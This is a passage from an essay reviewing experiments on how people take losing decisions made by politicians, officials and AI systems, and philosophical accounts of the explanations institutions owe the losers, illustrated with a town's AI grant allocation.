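
The person who explains a decision is usually the one who made it and so has an interest in defending it, whereas a losing politician does not. On election night, losing party leaders often tell their supporters that the contest was fair and that they accept the result. Esaiasson, Arnesen and Werner (2023), in *How to be Gracious about Political Loss*, tested whether similar messages work for policy decisions, such as a ban on begging or a higher road toll for diesel cars.

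In three experiments, some participants received a "good loser" message in which a leader from their own side reminded them of the rules of the democratic game. Others received a message in which the leader only lamented the result, and a control group received neither. The lament also shows the losers that somebody important shares their disappointment, so if they mainly want sympathy, it should work about as well as the good loser message.

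The figures below show how much each message changed the ratings given by people who disliked the decision, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level. The questionnaires differed, so the figures are best compared within a row.

| Experiment | Good-loser message: fairness | Lament: fairness | Good-loser message: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2017–18 | +0.88* | +0.27 | +0.13 |
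| Norway, 2017 | +0.35* | +0.06 | +0.29* |
| Norway, 2018 | +0.30* | +0.22* | +0.16 |

Among the 481 losers in the Swedish experiment, the message raised the average fairness rating from 3.46 to 4.34. Esaiasson, Arnesen and Werner note that this increase is about as large as the gap between winners and losers, which was 0.93. Yet the message had no detectable effect on whether losers would accept the decision or comply with it. The estimate for acceptance is imprecise (95% range roughly −0.3 to +0.6), so the experiment cannot rule out a worthwhile effect.

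The 2017 Norwegian experiment, which used video, gives the clearest evidence that such messages can soften a loss. The good-loser message raised losers' fairness ratings by 0.35 from a base of 3.74, while the lament made almost no difference. This was the only one of the three experiments in which the message clearly raised acceptance, by 0.29 from a base of 3.52, though it did not clearly raise trust in the politician. Before watching, 67% of participants in the Norwegian survey had said it was important or very important to accept decisions on major social issues once they were made. The message may therefore have worked by reminding people of a principle they already held.

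The 2018 experiment, with 1,394 losers, weakens the case somewhat. The good-loser message raised fairness ratings again, but the lament raised them nearly as much. Esaiasson, Arnesen and Werner also found that it made no difference whether the message came from a political leader or a local newspaper, which counts against the idea that losers need to hear from someone on their own side. Losers who opposed the diesel toll gave fairness ratings 0.44 lower than those who opposed the begging ban, a larger difference than any of the messages made.

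The researchers preregistered both Norwegian experiments. Their plan for the 2018 experiment included a second question, on how reasonable the decision was, but they later moved it to a robustness check to keep the three experiments comparable, according to the supporting information, *How to be civil about political loss* (2020). The good-loser message had a smaller effect on that question (0.20), just short of statistical significance. In Sweden, losers who received the message rated the decision no better than those who did not. The messages seem to have improved people's opinion of the process while leaving most of them convinced that the decision was wrong.

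Reasons may also work less well on people who care strongly about the issue. In the Swedish experiment, the estimated effect on fairness fell from 1.07 among losers who thought the issue unimportant to 0.70 among those who thought it most important. In Norway in 2017, it fell from 0.44 to 0.25. At the top of both scales, the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### Telling losers that the contest was fair

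Hansson, Persson and colleagues (2021), in *Losing sense of fairness*, measured what losers did instead of asking how they felt. They recruited 444 people online and paired them to compete at a tedious task. Each participant saw 24 tables of zeros and ones. For half the tables they only clicked a button, and for the other half they had 30 seconds to count the zeros. The higher scorer in each pair won a bonus of 50 tokens, worth £5.

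After learning the result, some participants learned that they and their opponent had faced equal numbers of easy and difficult tables. The researchers asked the rest to guess how the difficult tables had been divided. Each loser could then take up to 20 tokens from the winner.

Losers who knew that the contest had been fair took 12.78 tokens on average, and the other losers took 14.86. The difference, worth about 21 pence, is small by the usual standards (d = 0.28, or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation). Winners, who could give tokens away, gave about 8 in both groups. Knowing that the contest had been fair therefore changed how losers behaved but had no detectable effect on winners, which fits Brockner and Wiesenfeld's view that procedure matters most to people with bad outcomes.

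The information reduced selfishness, but the experiment by Hansson and colleagues does not show that it did so by correcting a false belief. They found some sign that losers who lack information assume the worst. Losers who had to guess thought on average that 54.4% of the difficult tables had come to them, when the true share was 50%. But those who suspected a greater disadvantage did not take significantly more tokens, although the researchers had predicted that they would.

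The result could have another explanation. Only the uninformed participants had to estimate who had faced the harder tables, and they did so just before deciding how much to take. The question alone could have made them wonder whether the contest had been rigged. If so, the experiment may overstate how much an institution would gain by telling people who had never doubted its procedure that it was fair.

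The effect seems to have come mostly from people who scored well and lost anyway. In that group, informed losers took 12.46 tokens and uninformed losers took 15.69. Among losers with low scores, the gap was only 0.61 tokens and could easily be due to chance. Hansson and colleagues had not planned this comparison and call it suggestive, but it is plausible, because someone who just misses a grant has more reason to wonder about the judging than someone who came last.

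### Which routes the evidence favours

Reasons that rule out bias have the best experimental support for softening a loss. Reminders about the rules raised losers' opinion of the process, and a fact about the rules made losers take less from the people who had beaten them. Both had these effects without persuading anyone that the outcome was good, as one would expect if losers mainly wanted to know that nobody had cheated them.

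More studies support shifting the blame, but most of them come from workplaces, and the decision-maker needs a real constraint to blame. Respect seems to strengthen an explanation that has content, but to do harm when it replaces one. There is least evidence that reasons change losers' minds about the decision itself. Few of these studies were designed to change minds, and the results for people with a moral stake in the outcome suggest that it would be difficult.

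Reasons also improved opinions of the process more reliably than they increased acceptance. An institution that explains its decisions well can expect many of the people who lose by them to think it fairer, but fewer, perhaps very few, to become more willing to accept the decisions. It also has to be able to support what it tells them. Hansson and colleagues could truthfully state that each player had faced twelve difficult tables, but a hospital or a ministry can seldom prove its fairness with one number.

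## How people take a loss when an AI decides and gives reasons

People often rate an automated decision as less fair than the same decision by a person, a difference that researchers call the human–AI fairness gap. A machine's explanation of a refusal therefore usually starts at a disadvantage. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach studied predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants rated decisions by a machine alone as the least fair, and machine predictions with a lot of human involvement as the most fair.

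In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

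The fairness gap between human and automated decisions doesn't appear everywhere. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) cites studies in which people preferred automated decisions, for example in traffic control and university admissions. It also reports the most detailed experiment so far on whether reasons can narrow the gap where it exists.

### Five versions of the same refusal

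Henning and Langenbach recruited 4,250 adults, roughly representative of the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read about three people whose requests to a public body were refused. M, an asylum seeker from Afghanistan living in a reception centre in Cologne, asked to move to Hamburg, where his sister lived. L wanted a bilingual daycare place for her three-year-old daughter within walking distance of home. A, who had a degree in business psychology, applied for a master's programme in psychology.

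In half of the groups, an official named Meyer signed the letters. In the other half, the letters were unsigned and stated that the decision was made "completely automatically and without human involvement". The letters also gave one of five kinds of reason, which the table paraphrases for two of the cases.

| Reason | M's request to move | L's request for a daycare place |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refusal only | Refusal only |
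| Empty | The refusal follows the current regulations on moving asylum seekers | The authority allocates places under the applicable regulations |
| Abstract rule | A move requires family reunification or something equally important, and only spouses and minor children count as family | Places depend on capacity at the chosen centres, so that children get care near home on the date requested |
| Causal | The rule, plus: no such relative lives in Hamburg, and no other weighty reason is apparent | The rule, plus: the centres you named have no free place |
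| Counterfactual | The rule, plus: you could have moved if your wife or minor child lived there instead of your sister | The rule, plus: you might have had an offer if you had considered centres further away |

Participants rated how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, both on seven-point scales. Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings because they were closely correlated (r = 0.88). When no reason was given, an official's refusal scored 3.22 and an automated one 2.66. The next table shows how much each kind of reason added to these scores, and how much lower automated refusals still scored than human ones.

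| Reason | Gain for an official | Gain for a machine | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.56 |
| Empty | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Abstract rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.17 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

The letter's explanation mattered more than whether an official or a machine had decided. Machine letters that explained the individual case scored about 3.8, compared with about 3.6 for officials' letters that gave an empty reason or only the rule. Most of the benefit came from applying the rule to the person. The causal letters added a statement about the case to the text of the abstract-rule letters, which raised the score by another 0.48 for an official and 0.74 for a machine. German administrative law nevertheless exempts some automated decisions from the usual duty to give reasons.

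Individual reasons closed between 60% and 70% of the gap between human and machine, but the result varied by case. For the master's programme, the gap fell to less than a tenth of a point. For the daycare place, it fell from 0.63 to 0.26 with a causal reason and 0.36 with a counterfactual one, and both remaining differences were statistically significant. Henning and Langenbach conclude that the gap also effectively closed in the refugee case, but this is less convincing. The remaining differences there were 0.18 and 0.22, about as large as in the three cases combined, and they may have missed significance only because a single case gives a less precise estimate.

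Even the best explanations did not persuade people that the refusals were fair. The highest fairness score, for an official who gave a causal reason, was about 4, the midpoint of the scale. The letters also contained little defense of the rules behind the refusals. M could learn that a sister does not count as close family, but not why, so he received a descriptive explanation with hardly any justification.

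Causal and counterfactual reasons did about equally well overall, but in the daycare case the causal letter did clearly better, perhaps because it worked as an excuse. It gave a shortage as the cause, while the counterfactual letter implied that L had been too choosy. Neither letter in M's case gave him a reason to blame himself, and participants rated the two about the same.

For the master's programme, participants oddly thought an empty reason fairer than the actual rule when an official had decided. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the rule may have been too long. Another possible explanation is that the rule seemed to favour the applicant. It set a grade limit of 2.10, and participants knew that A had 1.90, which is better in the German system. The letter also listed a relevant degree as a requirement, but only the individual reasons stated that A had too few credits in biological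 psychology. Giving a rule without explaining how it applies to the applicant can apparently make a correct refusal look like a mistake.

The empty reason generally helped, though it contained nothing an applicant could check. When an official made the decision, it helped about as much as citing the rule. When a machine decided, citing the rule helped somewhat more, so people may be less willing to assume that a machine had a good reason it didn't give.

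A single fact settled each of these simple decisions. Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves so that the same wording would suit a person and a machine. A model with hundreds of inputs may not allow an explanation as short as "the centres you named have no free place", and it is unknown whether a longer or vaguer one would work as well.

### Rejected job applicants

In *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), 921 working-age Austrians imagined being turned down for a job themselves, whereas participants in the German experiment judged what had happened to strangers. The Austrians took the part of Ms or Mr Huber, who applied to become a senior marketing manager, was asked overly personal questions in an interview, and then received a rejection by email. For half of them, an AI chatbot conducted the interview and chose who went through to the next round, while for the others a human recruiter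 did both.

Half of the emails gave the contrastive explanation that the successful candidates had at least 15 years of experience in the field, plus senior management and industry experience. The other emails gave no explanation.

When the AI had decided, the explanation raised all four ratings on a five-point scale: outcome fairness by 0.34, process fairness by 0.40, quality of personal treatment by 0.55 and willingness to recommend the company by 0.38. When a human recruiter had decided, the explanation also raised the last three ratings, but the rating for outcome fairness rose by only 0.05, which could easily be chance.

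Explanations helped the AI more than the human recruiter on outcome fairness and personal treatment, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The difference went the same way on the other two measures but was not statistically significant. An AI that explained its decision did about as well on outcome fairness as a human who did not (2.18 for both), and a human who explained did best on every measure.

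In both experiments, giving reasons improved ratings of machine decisions more than ratings of human ones. People may assume that a human decision-maker has read the application and thought about it, but want evidence of this from a machine. Neither experiment tested this explanation. Henning and Langenbach did check whether the human decisions were already rated too highly for reasons to raise the ratings much, and found that the ratings were not clustered at the top of the scale.

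In the Austrian study, no average fairness rating rose above 2.32, so even applicants who learned why they had lost generally disagreed that the company had treated them fairly. The unpleasant interview probably contributed, since explaining that another candidate had 15 years of experience doesn't justify asking intrusive questions.

### When the outcome outweighs the explanation

Everyone in both of these experiments read about a refusal, so neither allowed a comparison between the effect of an explanation and the effect of winning. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) varied both the explanation and the outcome. Their 929 German participants tested what they believed was a planned AI system for allocating tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. For each, participants answered three questions about their wishes and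 circumstances, waited while 40 other people supposedly did the same, and learned what they had got. The researchers randomly chose which two of the four results would match the participant's wishes.

Before the result appeared, one group saw no explanation. Another read a short list of the factors the AI had considered, such as experience and preferred way of working. A third received a technical account that described the optimization method and included a diagram of a neural network and a table of what the other participants supposedly wanted.

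Getting the preferred result raised acceptance of the decision by 0.69 points on a five-point scale, perceived fairness of the procedure by 0.83 and perceived fairness of the outcome by 1.44. On the 0-to-1 scale used in the Swedish experiments, the effect is 0.17 for acceptance and 0.21 for procedural fairness. The effect on procedural fairness is close to the 0.196 that Esaiasson and colleagues estimated in their first experiment, although voters and officials made the decisions in the Swedish studies.

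The explanations made no detectable difference to any of this. Esch and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit with and without an effect. The data fitted "no effect" of transparency on acceptance some 300 times better than they fitted an effect. The researchers had also expected a short explanation to help most after a bad result, but the data were evidence against that too. Bayes factors depend partly on how large an effect the researchers consider possible beforehand, and vague assumptions favour "no effect", so the direction of this result deserves more weight than the exact ratio.

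This is hard to reconcile with the German letters, in which even an abstract rule raised the rated fairness of automated refusals by almost half a point. The timing may matter, because the letters gave a reason with the refusal, when a reader would want one, while the AI's explanation came before participants knew whether they had won. The AI's explanation also contained less new information, since participants had just typed in most of the facts that the short version listed. It was the same for everybody, so nobody learned why she in particular had missed out on the allotment. Esch and colleagues acknowledge that they explained how the system decided but not why.

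A second experiment from the same university used a real allocation. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied 329 students in 39 courses where the lecturer had to hand out topics for presentations or projects. Students ranked the topics online. In some courses the lecturer claimed to be allocating the topics personally, and in others the lecturer said an AI would do it. The same matching algorithm made the allocation in every course. Lecturers who claimed to be deciding paused for two or three minutes to make the claim believable. In 20 of the courses, students also heard twice that the process was fair.

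Neither the supposed decision-maker nor the assurance of fairness made a difference. Average fairness ratings in the four groups were between 3.66 and 3.79 on a five-point scale. In both cases, the data fitted "no effect" about five times better than an effect, which is moderate evidence. Students' fairness ratings, trust, satisfaction and outrage were all correlated with how favourable they thought their topic was.

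That last result is weaker than it looks. The researchers could not assign good and bad topics at random, and they asked students to rate how favourable their topic was in the same survey as the other questions. A student who resented the procedure may have rated her topic lower because of it. The lack of a fairness gap is more informative, because the researchers randomly assigned each course a supposed decision-maker. It suggests that people mind an AI less when the task is simple and the stakes are low, but it is little evidence about decisions on bail or liver transplants.

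The experiment also tested a very poor sort of reason, the assurance that "the process was fair", which a student has no way to check. Hansson and colleagues instead gave losers a specific fact about the contest. An institution that has such a fact would do better to state it than to describe itself as fair.

### A right of appeal

An institution can also let people who lose by a decision appeal it. An appeal gives them some voice after a system has decided without hearing them, and it might correct a mistake.

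Martin and Waldman ran nine surveys of 384 to 538 American respondents each for *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022). They submitted the paper in May 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so respondents had older kinds of software in mind. Each respondent read 20 to 30 short descriptions of a computer program that chose advertisements or songs, removed videos, screened job applicants or settled insurance claims. For each description, they used a slider from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. Some descriptions added that people could appeal to a review board.

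| Decision | No appeal mentioned | With an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33.23 | 35.83 |
| Bad outcome | −4.07 | 17.89 |
| Partly based on the day of the week | −21.87 | −13.12 |
| Partly based on race | −34.09 | −31.94 |

An appeal made a large difference after a bad outcome and almost none after a good one, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld would have predicted. But it did not make up for the loss, or for basing the decision on an arbitrary or discriminatory factor. When the outcome was bad and the program had used race, an appeal raised the rating from −43.59 to −33.17, still far below zero.

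The 22-point benefit after a bad outcome probably overstates what an appeal adds in practice. It comes from comparing different surveys, and respondents in one of them had read about no safeguard. Within the four surveys that varied the safeguard, an appeal scored 1 to 8 points higher than notifying people that a program had decided, and in two of them the difference was not statistically significant. Impact assessments and human oversight scored no higher than notification and sometimes lower.

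People may want an appeal because it might reverse a mistake, or because it shows that the institution takes them seriously. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) designed an experiment to separate these two motives in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems varied at random in who decided, in how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and in whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after rejection or an independent bias audit.

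Job seekers were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered human review after a rejection. An explanation raised the probability by 12.8 points, the option of a human evaluation from the start by 12.9, and an audit by 6.8. Having a human make the final decision raised it by 27.2 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% (28.5 points).

The value job seekers placed on an appeal hardly changed with the error rate, which suggests that they didn't want appeals only to correct errors. If the value were proportional to the error rate, an appeal worth 0.156 at an error rate of 20% would be worth 0.078 at 10% and 0.234 at 30%, a difference of 0.156. Wang and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than 0.03 in either direction. The value of an explanation was about as stable, within 0.05.

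This counts against the simplest version of the idea that people value procedures for their results, but it doesn't establish that they value procedures for the respect they show. The job seekers learned that a review was available but not how often it succeeded, and Wang and colleagues point out that people may have doubted whether it would work in a system that made so many mistakes. Someone might also have taken the offer of a review as a sign that the system made fewer mistakes than stated. Either way, an employer who makes its system more accurate and abolishes the appeal would take away something applicants want.

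Appeals and explanations work well together in principle. Only the individual letters stated that A had applied with 8 credits when the programme required 10. If she had in fact earned 10, she would need one of those letters to know what to contest. But none of these experiments tested whether people who receive a good explanation still want an appeal, or whether an appeal can make up for a bad explanation.

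### What the participants had lost

These studies differ in who bore the loss and what the researchers asked, which limits how far their results apply to people such as patients on a transplant list.

| Study | Whose loss | What participants rated or chose |
|---|---|---|
| Henning and Langenbach | A stranger's | Fairness |
| Martin and Waldman | A stranger's | Legitimacy |
| *Rejected by an AI?* | Their own, imagined | Fairness, personal treatment, willingness to recommend |
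| Esch and colleagues, four allocations | Their own, in a test without consequences | Fairness, trust, acceptance, intention to use the system |
| Esch and colleagues, course topics | Their own, real but minor | Fairness, trust, emotions |
| Wang and colleagues | None yet | Choice between systems, acceptability of each |

People who only observe a decision may be easier to satisfy than those who lose by it. In the German experiment, parents rated the daycare refusals 0.15 lower than other participants did, presumably because they could more easily imagine being in L's position. Having children made no significant difference in the other two cases. L herself, who had six months to find another daycare place, might have given an even lower rating.

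These studies provide no direct evidence that a good individual reason from an AI makes people who have really lost more willing to abide by the decision. Only the test with four allocations measured acceptance of a decision, and there the explanations had no effect. The course-topic experiment was the only one that involved a real loss, but it included no substantive explanation and did not measure acceptance. None of the studies included an explanation of a vote's result.

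A rough calculation suggests that giving a causal reason for an automated refusal might raise acceptance by a little under half a point on a seven-point scale. In Germany, a causal reason raised observers' ratings of the fairness of such refusals by 1.22 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.20 of its length. The first Swedish experiment put the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance at 0.378, and multiplying the two gives 0.077 of the scale's length. Winning raised acceptance by about 2.4 points on the same question. Half a point is an optimistic guess, because the Swedish figure may be too high and comes from imagined decisions by voters and officials.

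People may also accept an AI system that they don't consider legitimate. Wang and colleagues asked the job seekers in their study how legitimate they thought AI hiring was and whether they would apply to employers who used it. On average, they rated its legitimacy at 2.85 out of 5 and their intention to apply at 3.24. About 8% doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. People who need a job may have little choice, so an employer can't conclude from a large number of applications that applicants consider its system legitimate.

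## What the losing parties are owed

An institution can owe people reasons even if those reasons persuade nobody. A judge who sends a man to prison has to tell him why, whether or not he is persuaded. A message can also improve people's opinion of a decision without giving them anything they had a right to. The empty letters in Henning and Langenbach's experiment made refusals seem fairer, but L could not have used hers to check whether anybody had applied the rules correctly.

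Experiments on acceptance cannot settle what an institution owes the people who lose, because people can accept a decision that is not legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions often treat public acceptance as legitimacy, confusing perceived with normative legitimacy. The public thought well of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such misplaced approval to be especially common with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, calculation looks objective, and companies keep the details secret.

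The philosophical theories are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose a town has €50,000 a year for one community project. The council has bought an AI system that reads the applications, estimates how many residents would regularly use each project, and funds the one with the most users per euro. The last two applicants each need the full amount. A football club wants floodlights so that its 400 players can train on winter evenings. A lunch club wants to rebuild the kitchen where volunteers cook for 60 pensioners, many of whom would otherwise eat alone. The floodlights would serve eight people for every €1,000 and the kitchen 1.2, so the system funds the floodlights. What does the town have to tell the lunch club?

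### A duty to the whole community

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) starts by defining power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. To govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution runs. The town is governing when it decides what counts as a good project, because every club has to accept its decision.

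Lazar thinks such power is open to objection even when its holder means well. It exposes people to wrongful interference, sets some above others, and can prevent the community from making its own decisions about shared life. A good result may outweigh these objections but does not remove them. He therefore asks what the power is for, how its holder uses it, and who has the right to use it. Procedural legitimacy concerns how the power is used. The holder must keep within limits, apply public rules consistently, let people see and answer the evidence against them, and be accountable afterwards. Proper authority concerns who has the right to use the power, and for governing power Lazar traces that authority to democratic authorisation.

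Applied to the town, his argument runs as follows:

1. The town uses the AI system to govern.
2. Governing power needs procedural legitimacy and proper authority, unless some extremely valuable goal can be reached in no other way.
3. The town has neither unless residents can find out whether it has both.
4. Residents cannot find out unless the town can explain how the system decides and who authorised it.
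5. So the town must be able to explain.

Lazar claims that power lacks legitimacy if nobody can verify it, and this is the claim that most needs defending. His defence is partly practical, since people cannot hold officials to a rule unless they can tell whether the officials followed it. He also argues that people are not the equals of the powerful if they cannot tell whether the powerful are treating them as equals. His example for authority is a town that uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as special constables against littering, notifies only them, and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. The computer did select him, but he cannot prove it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give him authority and failed.

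Lazar also argues that a good justification isn't enough if it leaves out how the decision was made. A mere justification, as he calls it, tells people why an act was permissible, while a justifying explanation also tells them how and why it came about. Imagine that the council's press officer writes a convincing essay on the value of floodlights, when the system actually chose the football club because its application was longer. Every sentence in the essay could be true, but residents would learn nothing about how the town spends their money. Lazar doesn't settle for justifying explanations either, because the public may need an explanation most when the decision had no justification. His example is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of debt notices to people on benefits. A lawsuit revealed that it worked by averaging incomes, a rule that the government had no right to apply.

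The most distinctive part of Lazar's argument is that institutions owe explanations primarily to the political community, though he accepts that they also have duties to the people they decide about. Suppose the floodlights were the better project, but the company that built the system had picked the formula without asking the council. Lazar would say that every resident has a valid complaint about who is running the town, even though the lunch club may have none about the result. The town therefore need not write to every loser, but it must be able to explain the system when asked, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow. If publishing the details would help applicants game the formula, the town can explain them to elected representatives instead.

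This is a strong argument for treating explanation as more than good customer service, but it implies that the lunch club is owed hardly more than any other resident. That seems a mistake, even for practical reasons alone. The clubs that lose have the strongest motive to check the decision, and they know facts that nobody else does, such as how many meals leave the kitchen by van. If the town doesn't tell them enough to find an error, the wider community will probably never hear of it.

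A common objection is that results matter more than explanations, since most patients would prefer a drug that works better to one that doctors understand better. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because trials can verify that a drug works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same thing. The liver scheme is only partly like this. Statisticians can compare its survival predictions with what happened to patients, but the patients are competing for the same livers, and no trial can establish whether years of life should count for more than an equal chance at every age. Similarly, the town can count the football players next winter, but it can't determine by counting whether users per euro was the right measure.

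### Duties to the people who lose

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a statistical model to identify poorly performing teachers. Some colleagues of Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher there, lost their jobs partly because of their scores, and nobody could tell them why. Bax asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) discusses her question alongside Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns the charge against him, and argues that individuals have a right to an explanation.

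The right protects what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to tell decision-makers what matters to them, plan their lives around the rules, and get mistakes corrected. People have a strong interest in this ability when they deal with hierarchical institutions they cannot avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and most employers. A right also has to protect that interest better than the alternatives would, without imposing a burden that anyone could reasonably refuse to bear.

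To object to a rule, or to the way an official applied it, people need a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need a causal explanation of what generally leads to success. The lunch club should therefore learn that the decision depends on users per euro, why the council prefers that measure, and what tends to raise a project's score. It could then argue for a different measure, point out that the system had not counted the people who get their meals by van, or open the kitchen to the school next door and apply again.

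Vredenburgh proposes a general description of the rules, along with free experts to help people use it, as caseworkers do for people on benefits. She does not think everybody has a right to a personal letter, because writing one for each case would cost too much. Her requirements are stricter for harms and entitlements than for benefits like the town's grant, for which an AI system could serve as the expert. If the stakes are low enough, the right to an explanation does not apply. In the German experiment, letters that applied the rule to the individual case did much better than those that only stated it, yet Vredenburgh's theory would often allow an institution to send only the rule.

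Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, points to a difficulty with such a right, which is that the reasons for wanting it call for explanations that may be impossible to extract from automated systems. Vredenburgh answers that a simpler model can often describe roughly how a complex one behaves, though she concedes that the simplification may mislead people into thinking they understand. She would forbid an institution to use a system that allocates harms or entitlements if the stakes are high and people have no chance to learn how to comply. In such a case, the town could not defend using its software by saying it was too complicated to explain.

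Reuben Binns, in a 2018 article that Lazar cites, insists that the reasons be ones the lunch club could accept. Neither Lazar nor Vredenburgh requires this. Binns borrows the idea of public reason from John Rawls, who held that a state should justify its use of power by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. On this view, the council could say that it wants scarce money to reach many residents, but not that sport is a nobler way to spend time than lunch. Lazar thinks it probably matters more that the reasons are on the public record, where people can object to them.

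The philosopher T. M. Scanlon sets a harder test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so many people's small losses do not add up to one large complaint. Scanlon imagines a technician at a television station who is trapped in electrical equipment that is causing him pain during a World Cup match. Freeing him at once would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. No single viewer has a complaint as serious as his, however many millions are watching, so the station must free him.

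Users per euro does exactly the kind of adding up that Scanlon rules out. To justify the rule to the lunch club, the town would have to compare one person with another: a player who misses some winter training, and a pensioner who loses her company at lunch. The comparison may go badly for the town. If the pensioner has clearly the stronger complaint, no wording of the letter will help, and the town needs a different rule. (Scanlon does let numbers break a tie between comparable complaints, so a rule that counted users could be fair among projects of similar importance.)

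A principle can pass Scanlon's test without anyone telling the losers about it. Rainer Forst, a German political theorist, addresses this with a right to justification. People subject to a rule can demand reasons for it, and those reasons must be reciprocal, meaning that nobody may claim for themselves what they deny to others. If the football club counts the parents who come to watch, the lunch club may count the families who no longer worry about a grandmother. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) draw on Forst and Jürgen Habermas to summarize the demand as taking responsibility, stating reasons and letting others challenge them. A letter alone would not satisfy this demand, because the lunch club would also need a way to reply and to question the rule itself.

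### Where the system's principles come from

All of this applies to the town, but somebody also has to decide what the AI system should aim at. Developers often answer that it should follow human intentions, or be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling object in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) that these answers give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that they ignore the need to justify how it operates to the people it influences. The town's system did what the council intended and was very helpful to the football club, but neither fact gives the lunch club a reason to accept the result.

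Gabriel and Keeling would instead align AI with principles produced by fair processes. The town would then have to tell the lunch club how it chose users per euro, and whether clubs like this one took part. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly favours principles that people have deliberated on and actively endorsed, and mentions efforts to derive them from representative samples of the public or from the communities most affected. Gabriel has also argued that AI in society's basic institutions must meet a standard of public justification, with particular attention to the worst-off. If the pensioners are among the town's poorest residents, that standard would require the council to explain why their poverty did not count.

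Consulting everybody before each decision would be slow. Some recent proposals have the AI anticipate what people would say, following Scanlon in looking for norms that diverse stakeholders would endorse. Henselmans and colleagues describe one, by Levine and colleagues (2026), in which a system models the objections of affected parties in advance. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest modifying this approach to centre on impartial deliberation. But Henselmans and colleagues point out that Habermas wanted actual discussion with the people affected, and that current language models simulate it poorly on contested ethical questions. A simulation of the lunch club might well raise the problem of loneliness, but it would have no information about the van.

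| Account | What the lunch club should learn |
|---|---|
| Lazar | Who authorised the system and how it decides, in a form that any competent resident could check |
| Vredenburgh | The rule, the main reasons for it, and what would improve the club's chances next year |
| Binns | Reasons for the rule that do not depend on one group's moral or religious outlook |
| Scanlon | Why no pensioner has a stronger complaint than a football player would have had |
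| Forst | Reasons that the town would also accept from others, and where the club can dispute them |
| Gabriel and Keeling | Which process produced the rule, and why that process was fair |
| Levine and colleagues | Which objections the system anticipated, and how it answered them |

### What an explanation must contain

Most of these demands fit under five headings: who authorised the system, what rule it applied, how it weighed the loser's claim, who would have borne the cost of the alternative, and what recourse remains. A letter that covered all five could still be short:

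> The council adopted this system in March by 14 votes to 9, and the head of community services is responsible for it. The system funds the project with the most regular users per euro. We estimated 60 users for your kitchen and 400 for the floodlights. We did not count how much each person would benefit. If we had funded the kitchen, 400 players would have had no pitch on winter evenings. You can send us corrections to our figures until 30 June, before we pay out any money, and an officer who can change the result will review them. The council will review the rule itself in September, and you may speak at that meeting.

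The letter's opening sentence meets Lazar's demand for an audit trail from the decision back to the voters. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) distinguishes understanding a decision from identifying who is responsible for it, and outsiders need both to hold a government to account. Software makes responsibility harder to trace. Stone and Mittelstadt note that automation often hands policy choices to outside experts whom nobody has authorised to make them. If the software company chose users per euro as the measure and the councillors never discussed it, the letter's opening sentence would be misleading however they had voted.

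Good procedures cannot fill that gap. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) discusses the Oversight Board, a court-like body that Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post. The board's published opinions give reasons, which can help legitimate how Meta moderates speech, but in Abiri's view they cannot explain why a company should have so much power over public debate. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) proposes that citizens help draft the principles on which developers must train the most advanced models. A town would need only a council vote after a public meeting.

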